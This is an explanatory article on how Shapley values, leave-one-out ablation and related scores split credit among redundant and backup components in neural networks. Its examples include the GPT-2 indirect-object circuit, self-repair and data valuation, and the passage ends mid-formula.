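# How Shapley values split credit among redundant and backup components

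## Ablation, the Shapley value and components that can replace each other

Neural networks often contain several components that can do the same job. If either of two components can do it alone, removing just one leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but removing both destroys that behaviour. A researcher who removes components one at a time will therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters.

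The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players produce and divide a payoff. The value averages a component's effect over many combinations of the other components, including some in which its substitutes are missing. Two interchangeable components therefore each receive part of the credit, whereas ablating them one at a time would give them none.

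### Attention heads and the residual stream

The components here are mostly attention heads, which are parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head's basic action as reading information from one token's vector and writing it to another's. A set of weights called the attention pattern determines which tokens the head reads from, and the head "attends" to a token when that token's weight is high.

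Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

Each head's output is a separate term in a sum, so a researcher can delete or replace that term without changing the other heads in the same layer. But heads in later layers take their input from the stream, so the edit changes their input and may change their output.

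### Ways of switching a component off

Ablation means replacing a component's output and watching what changes. There are three common replacements. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over some collection of prompts, and patching inserts the component's output from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a component's output, and inserts it into the Colosseum run. Only the landmark differs between the two prompts, so the test identifies components that process the landmark rather than those that only detect that the sentence is in English.

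These choices are not interchangeable. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suspected this in *Interpretability in the Wild* when zero ablation gave them noisy results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that zeroing also typically puts a network in a state unlike those of its training, unless the training itself included dropping layers. Mean ablation is gentler because it removes only the part of a head's output that varies from prompt to prompt, but it can be too gentle. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation because the mean ablations that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. A head that contributes only a constant would score nothing under mean ablation and possibly a great deal under zero ablation, so a component's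 score depends on how "off" is defined.

### Coalition value, leave-one-out and Shapley

Let N be the set of n components under study. For any subset S, the coalition value v(S) is the network's performance with only the components in S switched on. Performance can be accuracy or the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a specified wrong one. By convention, the empty set has value zero. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) gave each attention head of a multilingual model an on/off gate and subtracted the performance with every head off to make the empty set's value zero.

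The leave-one-out score of component i is the drop in performance when i alone is missing:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

The first-in score, v({i}) − v(∅), is the opposite of the ablation score. It measures the gain from restoring i when everything else is off. Both scores are marginal contributions, meaning changes in coalition value when i joins a given set, and they differ only in which set i joins.

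The Shapley value averages over all such sets. Put the components in a random order and switch them on one by one, noting how much performance rises as each one joins. The Shapley value of i is its average gain over all n! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Collecting the orders in which the same set S comes before i gives the usual formula:

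φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i, because they can be arranged in |S|! ways before it and the remaining components in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after it. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of sets of size |S| that exclude i. Each size from 0 to n − 1 therefore gets a total weight of 1/n, split evenly among the sets of that size.

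Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) point out in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that the leave-one-out score is one term of the Shapley value, with weight 1/n. The first-in score is another term with the same weight. In a model with 144 heads, the leave-one-out score has a weight of 1/144 in the average.

If either of two components, A and B, is enough for full performance, then v(∅) = 0 and v({A}) = v({B}) = v({A, B}) = 1. Each has a leave-one-out score of 1 − 1 = 0. In both possible orders, the component that joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = ½.

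Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry in patching experiments, using a logical OR gate, which is on when at least one input is on. Corrupting either input of a working gate has no effect (the leave-one-out result), but restoring either input after both have been corrupted brings the output back (the first-in result). With only two components, the Shapley value is the average of these two results.

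The number of coalition values needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each added component. For 144 heads it would be 2^144, more than 10^43, so researchers sample random orders instead. Shortcuts in the sampling can particularly affect components that have substitutes. Held and Yang stopped following each order once fewer than half the heads remained active, to tilt their estimates towards the mostly intact network. A component's substitutes are more often present in that state, so its measured contribution will tend to be smaller.

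### Four axioms, and why they force sharing

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing v(N) that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the scores of all components add up to v(N), the performance of the whole.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a component that never changes performance, whatever else is on or off, gets zero.
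- Additivity: if performance is the sum of two measures, a component's score is the sum of its scores on each.

Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives a version with three axioms, in which a broader efficiency condition also covers null players.

Efficiency and symmetry are the two axioms that force credit to be shared. They require the scores of A and B to add up to 1 and to be equal, so each is ½, with no averaging needed. (For k such components, each score is 1/k.) Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null player condition and additivity, but it fails efficiency because 0 + 0 does not add up to 1. Muschalik and colleagues note that the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally, also satisfies the other three, and that efficiency singles out the Shapley value in this family. The case for splitting credit between substitutes therefore rests heavily on wanting scores that add up to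 the total.

Economists knew about this disagreement before anyone ablated a neural network. Shapley compared his value with the competitive wage, which pays each labourer the marginal product at full production and is in effect a leave-one-out score. In another of his examples, traders own single gloves, and only a matched pair is worth a dollar. Suppose there are two right gloves and one left. A competitive market would price right gloves at zero, because one of them is surplus. The Shapley value gives each right-glove owner 1/6 of a dollar, because an owner adds a dollar only by arriving after the left-glove owner and before the other right-glove owner, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The left-glove owner gets the remaining 2/3.

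A gap between the two scores does not by itself prove that substitutes exist. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, silenced the neurons of a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders, first singly and then in combinations. Silencing neuron 0 alone did little harm, yet its Shapley value, estimated from 1,000 sampled orders, was the highest. A spare copy of the neuron cannot be the whole explanation. Cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal, even though silencing the whole neuron also disables that connection and did little harm.

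### Duplicates and backups

Components can replace each other in two ways. In the first, duplicates do the same job at the same time, and any one of them would be enough. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their results with an OR. In the second, a primary component does the job in the intact network, and a backup does little of it until something disables the primary. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates too, but warn that backups usually compensate only partially.

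Duplicates are less common in a transformer than the OR picture suggests, at least when the measure is the logit difference. Heads add to the residual stream, so two heads that write the same thing push the right answer's logit about twice as far as one, and removing one normally has a measurable effect. They become interchangeable when a later part of the network, or the measure itself, levels off. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) contains an example in which the measure levels off. In Qwen-VL 7B, a model that processes images and text, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the researchers ablated a group of 21 heads did not flip when they ablated any single head. Single ablations still lowered the logit margin, so each head contributes even though the heads look redundant when measured by flipped answers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, reports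 a different pattern, in which three heads act as backups for one another.

### The indirect object identification task

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the natural wrong answer is the subject, "John". Over 100,000 of these sentences, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

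They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Later heads use that information to pick the other name, and the questions about credit concern these later groups. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated subject, "John" |
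| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model and more once the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads and name movers depend on each other much as left and right gloves do, because a name mover that receives no signal about the repeated name attends more to "John". The negative name movers make the right answer less likely even in the intact model. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the prediction less confident, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes in training.

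Most groups in the circuit had several members, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had overlooked any name movers, and found the backups. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in the gap but removes which name it is. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed if these three heads had been the only ones able to supply the name.

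The researchers then repeated the search that had found the name movers, using path patching to replace each head's output only along its direct route to the logits while holding the other heads fixed. With the name movers gone, heads whose direct effects had been small became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues chose eight of these that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

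Of the eight backup heads, four already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 favoured the subject, and head 9.7 attended to the subject's second mention and pushed the output away from the subject. Part of the recovery came from the negative name movers, which opposed the right answer less after the knockout. One of them, 10.7, even began to support it. Some of what looks like substitution was therefore weaker opposition. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to losing heads, but they left the cause open. *The Hydra Effect* later studied such self-repair in language models beyond this task.

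Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, so a test of the intact behaviour alone would have missed the backups. The omission showed only when they knocked out further heads, because the full model then kept much of its performance and the smaller circuit did not.

The researchers needed the same method to show that individual heads belonged in the circuit. For each head, they first removed a chosen set of other heads, usually the rest of its group, and then measured how much performance changed when they also removed the head itself. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This test measures a head's marginal contribution to one coalition, which the researchers picked so that the head's effect would show. The Shapley value averages the head's marginal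 contributions over all coalitions, including the many in which a substitute is still active.

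## How leave-one-out and Shapley score exact duplicates

Exact duplicates are the simplest case in which a component's score depends on which other components are active. Suppose each of m components can alone perform the same function, which adds V to the network's performance, and extra active copies add nothing. The coalition value is then V for every set that contains at least one duplicate and 0 for every set that contains none. Other components do not affect the duplicates' scores if their contributions simply add to this one.

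A duplicate adds V to a set that contains no other duplicate and 0 to a set that already has one. Every score in the table below follows from this rule.

Each duplicate's leave-one-out score is 0 when m is at least 2, because another duplicate is still active. Its first-in score is V, because no other duplicate is active. The Shapley value averages a component's contribution over all orders in which the components can be added. A duplicate contributes V only if it comes before the other m − 1, and each of the m is equally likely to come first, so its Shapley value is V/m.

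The Banzhaf value averages a component's marginal contribution over all sets of the other components, weighting every set equally. Each of the other m − 1 duplicates is missing from half of these sets, so all of them are missing from a fraction 1/2^(m−1). A duplicate contributes V to those sets and nothing to the rest, so its Banzhaf value is V/2^(m−1).

| Number of duplicates (m) | Leave-one-out | First-in | Shapley | Banzhaf |
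|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | V | V | V |
| 2 | 0 | V | V/2 | V/2 |
| 3 | 0 | V | V/3 | V/4 |
| 11 | 0 | V | V/11 ≈ 0.091V | V/1024 ≈ 0.001V |

The last row would describe the three name movers and eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small if all eleven were exact duplicates, which they are not.

Only the Shapley values add up to V in every row. For three duplicates, the leave-one-out scores add up to 0, the first-in scores to 3V and the Banzhaf values to 3V/4. The same problem appears in finance, where Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, divide an investment process's performance among features that a manager can turn on or off, such as a return forecast or a borrowing limit. They also consider adding the features in one fixed order. The scores then add up to the right total, but whichever of two duplicates comes first gets all the credit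 for the pair, an arbitrary result that the Shapley value avoids.

### One formula for all four scores

The four scores differ in how much of the rest of the network is missing when a component joins. To make this precise, ablate each of the other components independently with probability t, the removal rate, and then measure the average gain from adding component i:

M_i(t) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of (1 − t)^|S| × t^(n−1−|S|) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

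A duplicate contributes V only when all m − 1 of the others are missing, which happens with probability t^(m−1). For duplicates, the formula therefore reduces to

M_i(t) = V · t^(m−1)

At a removal rate of t = 0, nothing else is missing, so the score is the leave-one-out score, which is 0 for two or more duplicates. For a single component, the exponent is zero and the score is V at every removal rate. At t = 1, everything else is missing, and the score is the first-in score, V. At t = ½, every set of other components is equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value, V/2^(m−1). The Shapley value is the average over all removal rates, so it equals the integral of V · t^(m−1) from 0 to 1, which is V/m.

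This last step is a case of a theorem that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Owen extended the coalition value from sets to probabilities. If component j is active with probability x_j, independently of the others, the expected performance is

f(x) = Σ over all S ⊆ N of v(S) × (product of x_j for j in S) × (product of 1 − x_j for j not in S)

This function is called the multilinear extension because it is linear in each x_j when the others are fixed. Its slope in x_i is the expected gain from switching i on. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that when all the other probabilities are equal, this slope is i's expected marginal contribution to a set that each other player joins with that probability. By Owen's theorem, the Shapley value is the average of the slope as the common probability runs from 0 to 1. At removal rate t, the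 probability of being active is 1 − t, so averaging over removal rates gives the same answer.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose each component arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, so that every order of arrival is equally likely. If component i arrives at moment u, each of the others has already arrived with probability u, so i joins at a removal rate of 1 − u. Averaging over the moment of arrival is therefore the same as averaging over orders. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives the algebraic proof, which uses the fact that the integral of t^s (1 − t)^(n−s−1) from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the Shapley weight of a set of size s.

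The formula also shows which removal rates contribute most to a duplicate's Shapley value. With two duplicates, M_i(t) rises linearly from 0 to V. With eleven, it stays close to zero for most of the range, reaching 0.001V at a removal rate of 0.5 and only 0.35V at 0.9. About 69% of the Shapley value of each of the eleven copies comes from removal rates above 0.9, where the network is nearly empty. A sampling shortcut that skips such states, as Held and Yang's did, would miss almost all of the credit.

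The Banzhaf value has a different weakness, which is that its scores fall quickly when a job has many duplicates. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight of each set as 1/2^(n−1), whatever its size. Most subsets of a large collection contain about half of it. In a model with 144 heads, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on sets that contain between 60 and 83 of the other 143. If many heads do the same job, such a set nearly always includes one of them already, so adding another rarely changes the result.

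A Banzhaf score can use a probability other than one half. Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023), in *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, define one in which each of the other neurons is active with any chosen probability d and removed with probability 1 − d. To shrink networks, they set d near the fraction of neurons they expected a good small network to need. They estimated that fraction by switching off neurons at random at different rates and looking for the rate at which the network's output varied most.

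With d = 0.2, each of three duplicates scores 0.8² × V = 0.64V, compared with 0.25V under the ordinary Banzhaf value and 0 under leave-one-out. The higher score suits the purpose because a network that keeps only a fifth of its neurons may well have lost the other two copies. The right removal rate for predicting what one ablation would do to the intact network is 0.

### The same result through dividends

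In 1963, the economist John Harsanyi found another way to derive the Shapley value. His method splits the coalition value into one piece for each set of components. The piece for a set B is its Harsanyi dividend, written θ(B) here. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) describes it as the part of the value that the members of B create jointly and that no smaller set within B creates. The coalition value v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S.

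*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) computes dividends starting with the smallest sets, subtracting from each larger set's value the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. With three duplicates, each component alone has a dividend of V. A pair is also worth V, but its two members' dividends add up to 2V, so the pair's dividend is −V. The triple is worth V too, and the dividends of the smaller sets inside it add up to 3V − 3V = 0, so its dividend is V. For any number of duplicates, the dividend is V for sets of odd size and −V for sets of even size.

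The negative dividend of a pair is its interaction, and it shows that the two components are substitutes. The positive dividend of the triple adds back the overlap that the three pairs subtracted once too often, as in the usual formula for the area of three overlapping circles. It does not mean that the three duplicates need each other.

All four scores are weighted sums of the dividends of the sets that contain the component. The leave-one-out score counts each dividend in full, because removing the component eliminates all of them. The first-in score counts only the component's own dividend. The Shapley value divides each dividend by the size of its set, so the members share it equally. The Banzhaf value halves each dividend's weight for each other member of the set.

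| Set containing A | Dividend | Leave-one-out weight | First-in weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | −V | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {A, C} | −V | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {A, B, C} | V | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Score of A** | | **0** | **V** | **V/3** | **V/4** |

The dividend of a set B counts toward component A's score only if all the other members of B are active. At removal rate t, this has probability (1 − t)^(|B|−1), which is the dividend's weight. Setting t to 0, 1 or ½ gives the leave-one-out, first-in and Banzhaf columns, and averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 1/|B|, the Shapley column.

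Leave-one-out counts A's ability to do the job alone at its full value of V, then subtracts the overlaps at full value too, which leaves zero. The Shapley value subtracts only A's share of each overlap.

### Partial overlap

Components in trained networks seldom overlap completely. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme* studies a game that covers both possibilities, in which each component i has a probability p_i of doing the job and the coalition succeeds if at least one member does:

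v(S) = 1 − (product of 1 − p_i for i in S)

The components are exact duplicates when every p_i equals 1 and overlap partially when the values are lower. For example, if two attention heads each supply the right answer on 80% of prompts, independently of each other, then both supply it on 64% of prompts, only the first on 16%, only the second on 16%, and neither on 4%. Accuracy is 0.80 with one head and 0.96 with both.

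Each head's leave-one-out score is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, the share of prompts that only that head can handle. Its first-in score is 0.80. At removal rate t, its expected contribution is 0.16 + 0.64t. The average over t from 0 to 1 is its Shapley value, 0.48, which gives the head full credit for the 16% of prompts that only it can handle and half the credit for the 64% that both can.

The two leave-one-out scores add up to 0.32, although the heads together reach an accuracy of 0.96. The shortfall of 0.64 is the share of prompts that both heads can handle. Adding a third head of the same kind raises accuracy to 0.992 but lowers each leave-one-out score to 0.032 and their sum to 0.096. The shortfall grows to 0.896, the share of prompts that at least two heads can handle. Each of the three heads has a Shapley value of about 0.331.

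### When a shortfall signals redundancy

Dividends give a general expression for the shortfall. The total v(N) counts each dividend once, but the sum of the leave-one-out scores counts it once for every member of its set. Hence, with v(∅) = 0,

v(N) − Σ LOO(i) = −Σ over all non-empty B of (|B| − 1) × θ(B)

Components that act independently have no joint dividends, so their shortfall is zero. Substitutes have negative pair dividends, which make the shortfall positive.

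A positive shortfall is good evidence of redundancy when adding a component never lowers performance. If components are added one at a time, their gains add up to v(N) whatever the order. If the leave-one-out scores add up to less, at least one component contributed more when it was added than it would have if added last. Components added later must have either made part of its contribution unnecessary or cancelled it. Cancellation is impossible if adding a component never lowers performance, so the cause must be redundancy.

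GPT-2 small's negative name movers show that language models do not always meet that condition. Suppose head X raises performance from 0 to 1, and head Y does nothing alone but cancels X's effect completely, so performance with both heads is 0. The leave-one-out score of X is 0 and that of Y is −1, so the shortfall is 1, even though neither head can replace the other.

A shortfall of zero is even weaker evidence, because components that need each other can offset duplicates. If two components contribute V only when both are present, removing either one loses all of V, so their leave-one-out scores sum to 2V. If a pair of duplicates is also worth V, each duplicate scores zero. The four scores therefore sum to 2V, which is also the combined value of the two pairs.

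### Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposition

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state as a general proposition that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values, whatever the players and the payoff, except in a degenerate case where no component contributes anything until all the others are present. Their proof splits the Shapley value into the leave-one-out score, weighted by 1/n, and an average over all the other orders. They conclude that the two scores must differ if this second part is not zero.

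That conclusion is too strong as worded. The scores also agree if the second part equals (n − 1)/n times the leave-one-out score. This occurs in an additive game, where a component contributes the same amount to every set. Moehle and colleagues call the additive case the one in which attribution is simple, and Behnam points out that every weighted average of marginal contributions then gives the same number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's own paper includes an additive game. The players are the tokens in one layer, the payoff is the total attention flow through that layer, and blocking a token always removes the same amount of flow. The scores can also agree in larger games that are not additive, if positive and negative interactions cancel exactly.

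Shapley values always add up to v(N), so leave-one-out scores can match them only if the shortfall is zero. They can't match when there is a group of exact duplicates, because each duplicate has a leave-one-out score of zero but a Shapley value of V/m.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the same case to explain why the difference matters. They imagine two internal representations that play an identical and critical role in a prediction, although the model needs only one of them. They add that the problem is especially severe when the payoff is whether the answer is right. On a single prompt, each component then looks either critical or irrelevant. They had in mind models based on Google's language model BERT, which can still perform well after losing some of their internal representations.

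### Dilution by copies

If a network gains another copy of a component, the Shapley value of every existing copy falls from V/m to V/(m + 1), even though the function matters as much as before. Suppose eleven duplicates perform a function worth 6 units of performance, and a single component performs another function worth 1. Each duplicate has a Shapley value of about 0.55, so the single component ranks above each of them, even though losing the duplicates' function would reduce performance six times as much.

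The group's Shapley values still add up to 6, so a researcher who already knows which components belong together can recover the function's importance by summing them. A ranked list of single heads does not show the grouping. Leave-one-out dilutes credit more abruptly, because adding a second copy reduces both copies' scores, and so their total, to zero. The first-in score does not dilute credit at all, but it gives the eleven duplicates a total of 66 units.

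The same effect occurs when researchers apply Shapley values to a model's inputs, usually with SHAP, which treats each input feature as a player. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) examine a version of SHAP that fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. They prove that adding m − 1 redundant features cuts the credit of the feature the model uses to 1/m of its former value. When they added redundant features to a malware dataset without changing the detectors, credit moved away from the features in use at close to the predicted rate, and the detectors' accuracy stayed the same.

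In the malware proof, the redundant features gain credit even though the model never uses them, because knowing one of them reveals the value of the feature it does use. Under ablation, however, a network component that never affects performance is a null player and gets no credit, so copies of a component dilute its credit only if they can do its job.

Copies also lower each other's scores when extra copies still help a little. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) considers a language model that solves a problem several times during training and reaches the answer by the same reasoning each time. The group's value grows logarithmically with the number of attempts. If one attempt is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69, two are worth log 3 ≈ 1.10, and the Shapley value gives each 0.55. Leave-one-out gives each 0.41, the amount the second attempt adds.

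### Repeated training points

Two papers derive the same formulas for training data, where the players are training examples and a coalition's value is the performance of a model trained on it. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) divides the examples into clusters and assumes that a cluster contributes its full worth u as soon as the training set contains one of its members. In a cluster of n examples, each has a leave-one-out score of 0 (unless n is 1), a Shapley value of u/n and a Banzhaf value of u/2^(n−1). *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) obtains the same leave-one-out and Shapley results for groups of interchangeable examples, and numerical checks matched its Shapley formula to three digits.

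Both papers show how dilution affects decisions about which data to delete. Brajovic and colleagues consider clusters of three, two, two and one examples. If all the clusters are worth the same, the three members of the largest have the lowest Shapley values. Someone who deletes the lowest-scoring examples first will remove all three before touching any other cluster, losing one function completely while two others still have a spare. Better estimates may not help. When the researchers pruned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, by Banzhaf value, the scores beat random deletion until about half the data was gone. After that, scores estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random deletion, while scores estimated from only 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead of it.

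Bai and Zhi found a similar problem when choosing which examples to keep. In a synthetic task with ten classes and room for ten examples, the ten with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average. A model trained on them reached 61.5% accuracy, barely better than the 60.1% from a random choice. A method that took account of the examples already chosen covered 9.7 classes and reached 89.5%.

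Recomputing the scores after every deletion would protect the last copy in the duplicate game. As copies are deleted, the Shapley value of each remaining copy rises from V/3 to V/2 and then to V, and the leave-one-out score of the last copy rises from 0 to V.

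## What ablation measures when backup heads take over

Ablating one component of a trained network often does less damage than you would expect from its output, because other components change their outputs when it is missing. A leave-one-out score measures only the damage that remains after this self-repair.

Researchers estimate the size of the repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount that the component's output in the residual stream adds directly to the right answer's logit. The total effect is the drop in that logit when they ablate the component and let everything after it recompute. This is a leave-one-out score, with the logit as the measure of performance. If nothing later in the network changed, the two effects would be equal.

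### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and stops just before his sport. The researchers ablated whole layers rather than single heads. They used resample ablation, a form of patching that replaces a layer's output with its output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 other prompts. They tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

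The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 promote the answer more strongly. They named this response after the Hydra, the mythical serpent that grew new heads when it lost one.

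The late MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, also contributed by lowering the top token's logit less after an ablation than they did in the intact model. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablation measured only about 30% of a layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts, and almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers.

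This model was trained without dropout, which counts against the guess by Wang and colleagues that dropout produces backup heads. The DeepMind team suggested, but did not test, that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate the loss.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual statements are a narrow kind of text, and removing a whole layer is a large change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary training text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Their main experiment tested Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of The Pile, the dataset it was trained on. They repeated it in other Pythia models and in models from the GPT-2 and Llama families. They again used resample ablation, and defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes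 a head's direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Pythia-410M might barely compensate for an ablated head on one token and overcompensate on another, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 of that model, the direct effect and the result of ablation had no clear relationship.

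Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing a large fraction of their measured effect. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded. Ranking components is more error-prone than finding a circuit, because unequal repair can reverse the order of two heads even when both clearly matter.

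### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair involves no other component doing anything new. Before computing logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm or a similar step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream. The divisor then shrinks, which scales up everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the change in the right token's logit for a head with nothing downstream is

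Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.20 to the existing logit and the ablation removes 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda measured the final LayerNorm's divisor when they ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough indication. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only rescaling can cause repair, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.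 A helpful head can therefore have a negative leave-one-out score even when no other head replaces it.

Another part of the repair comes from components that had been offsetting the ablated one. If a later component cancels 70% of what component P adds to the correct answer's logit, ablating P lowers that logit by only 30% of P's contribution. The later component cannot supply the answer, but its interaction with P is negative, as it is between substitutes, so a negative interaction does not prove that a component has a replacement.

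Rushing and Nanda traced some of this opposition to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for head 30.8, out of 11,008 in the layer, offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The responsible neurons changed with the prompt. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the examined tokens. Attention heads can produce this opposition too. The negative name mover 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the best-known of the copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict.

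The remaining possibility is that a later component takes over, as the word "backup" implies. Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, that the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and many layers each reduce its remaining error. If an early head has already copied the right name, later heads with the same ability have little left to correct. Ablating the early head leaves the error in place, and a later head then reduces it.

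In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, adding three times the output of head 21.1 to its own input reduced the head's direct effect, as expected if the output also signals that the job is done. This hypothesis does not fit every kind of head, because the heads that track previous tokens and repeated sequences did not appear to have replacements.

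### Switching on or responding in proportion

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on when its input fails from a component whose output always varies with its input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) separates these cases by disturbing a component in steps.

They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's activation with a parameter λ, which they call the dose. At λ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, and at λ = −1 it takes the value it has on the partner statement. At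 λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement is present.

At each dose, they measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict. These components were smaller than heads, mostly single neurons. The researchers replaced each one's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core disturbed to the same degree, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. A component that switches on would stay flat as λ decreases and then jump. A component that responds in proportion would follow a straight line:

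E(λ) = own + γλ

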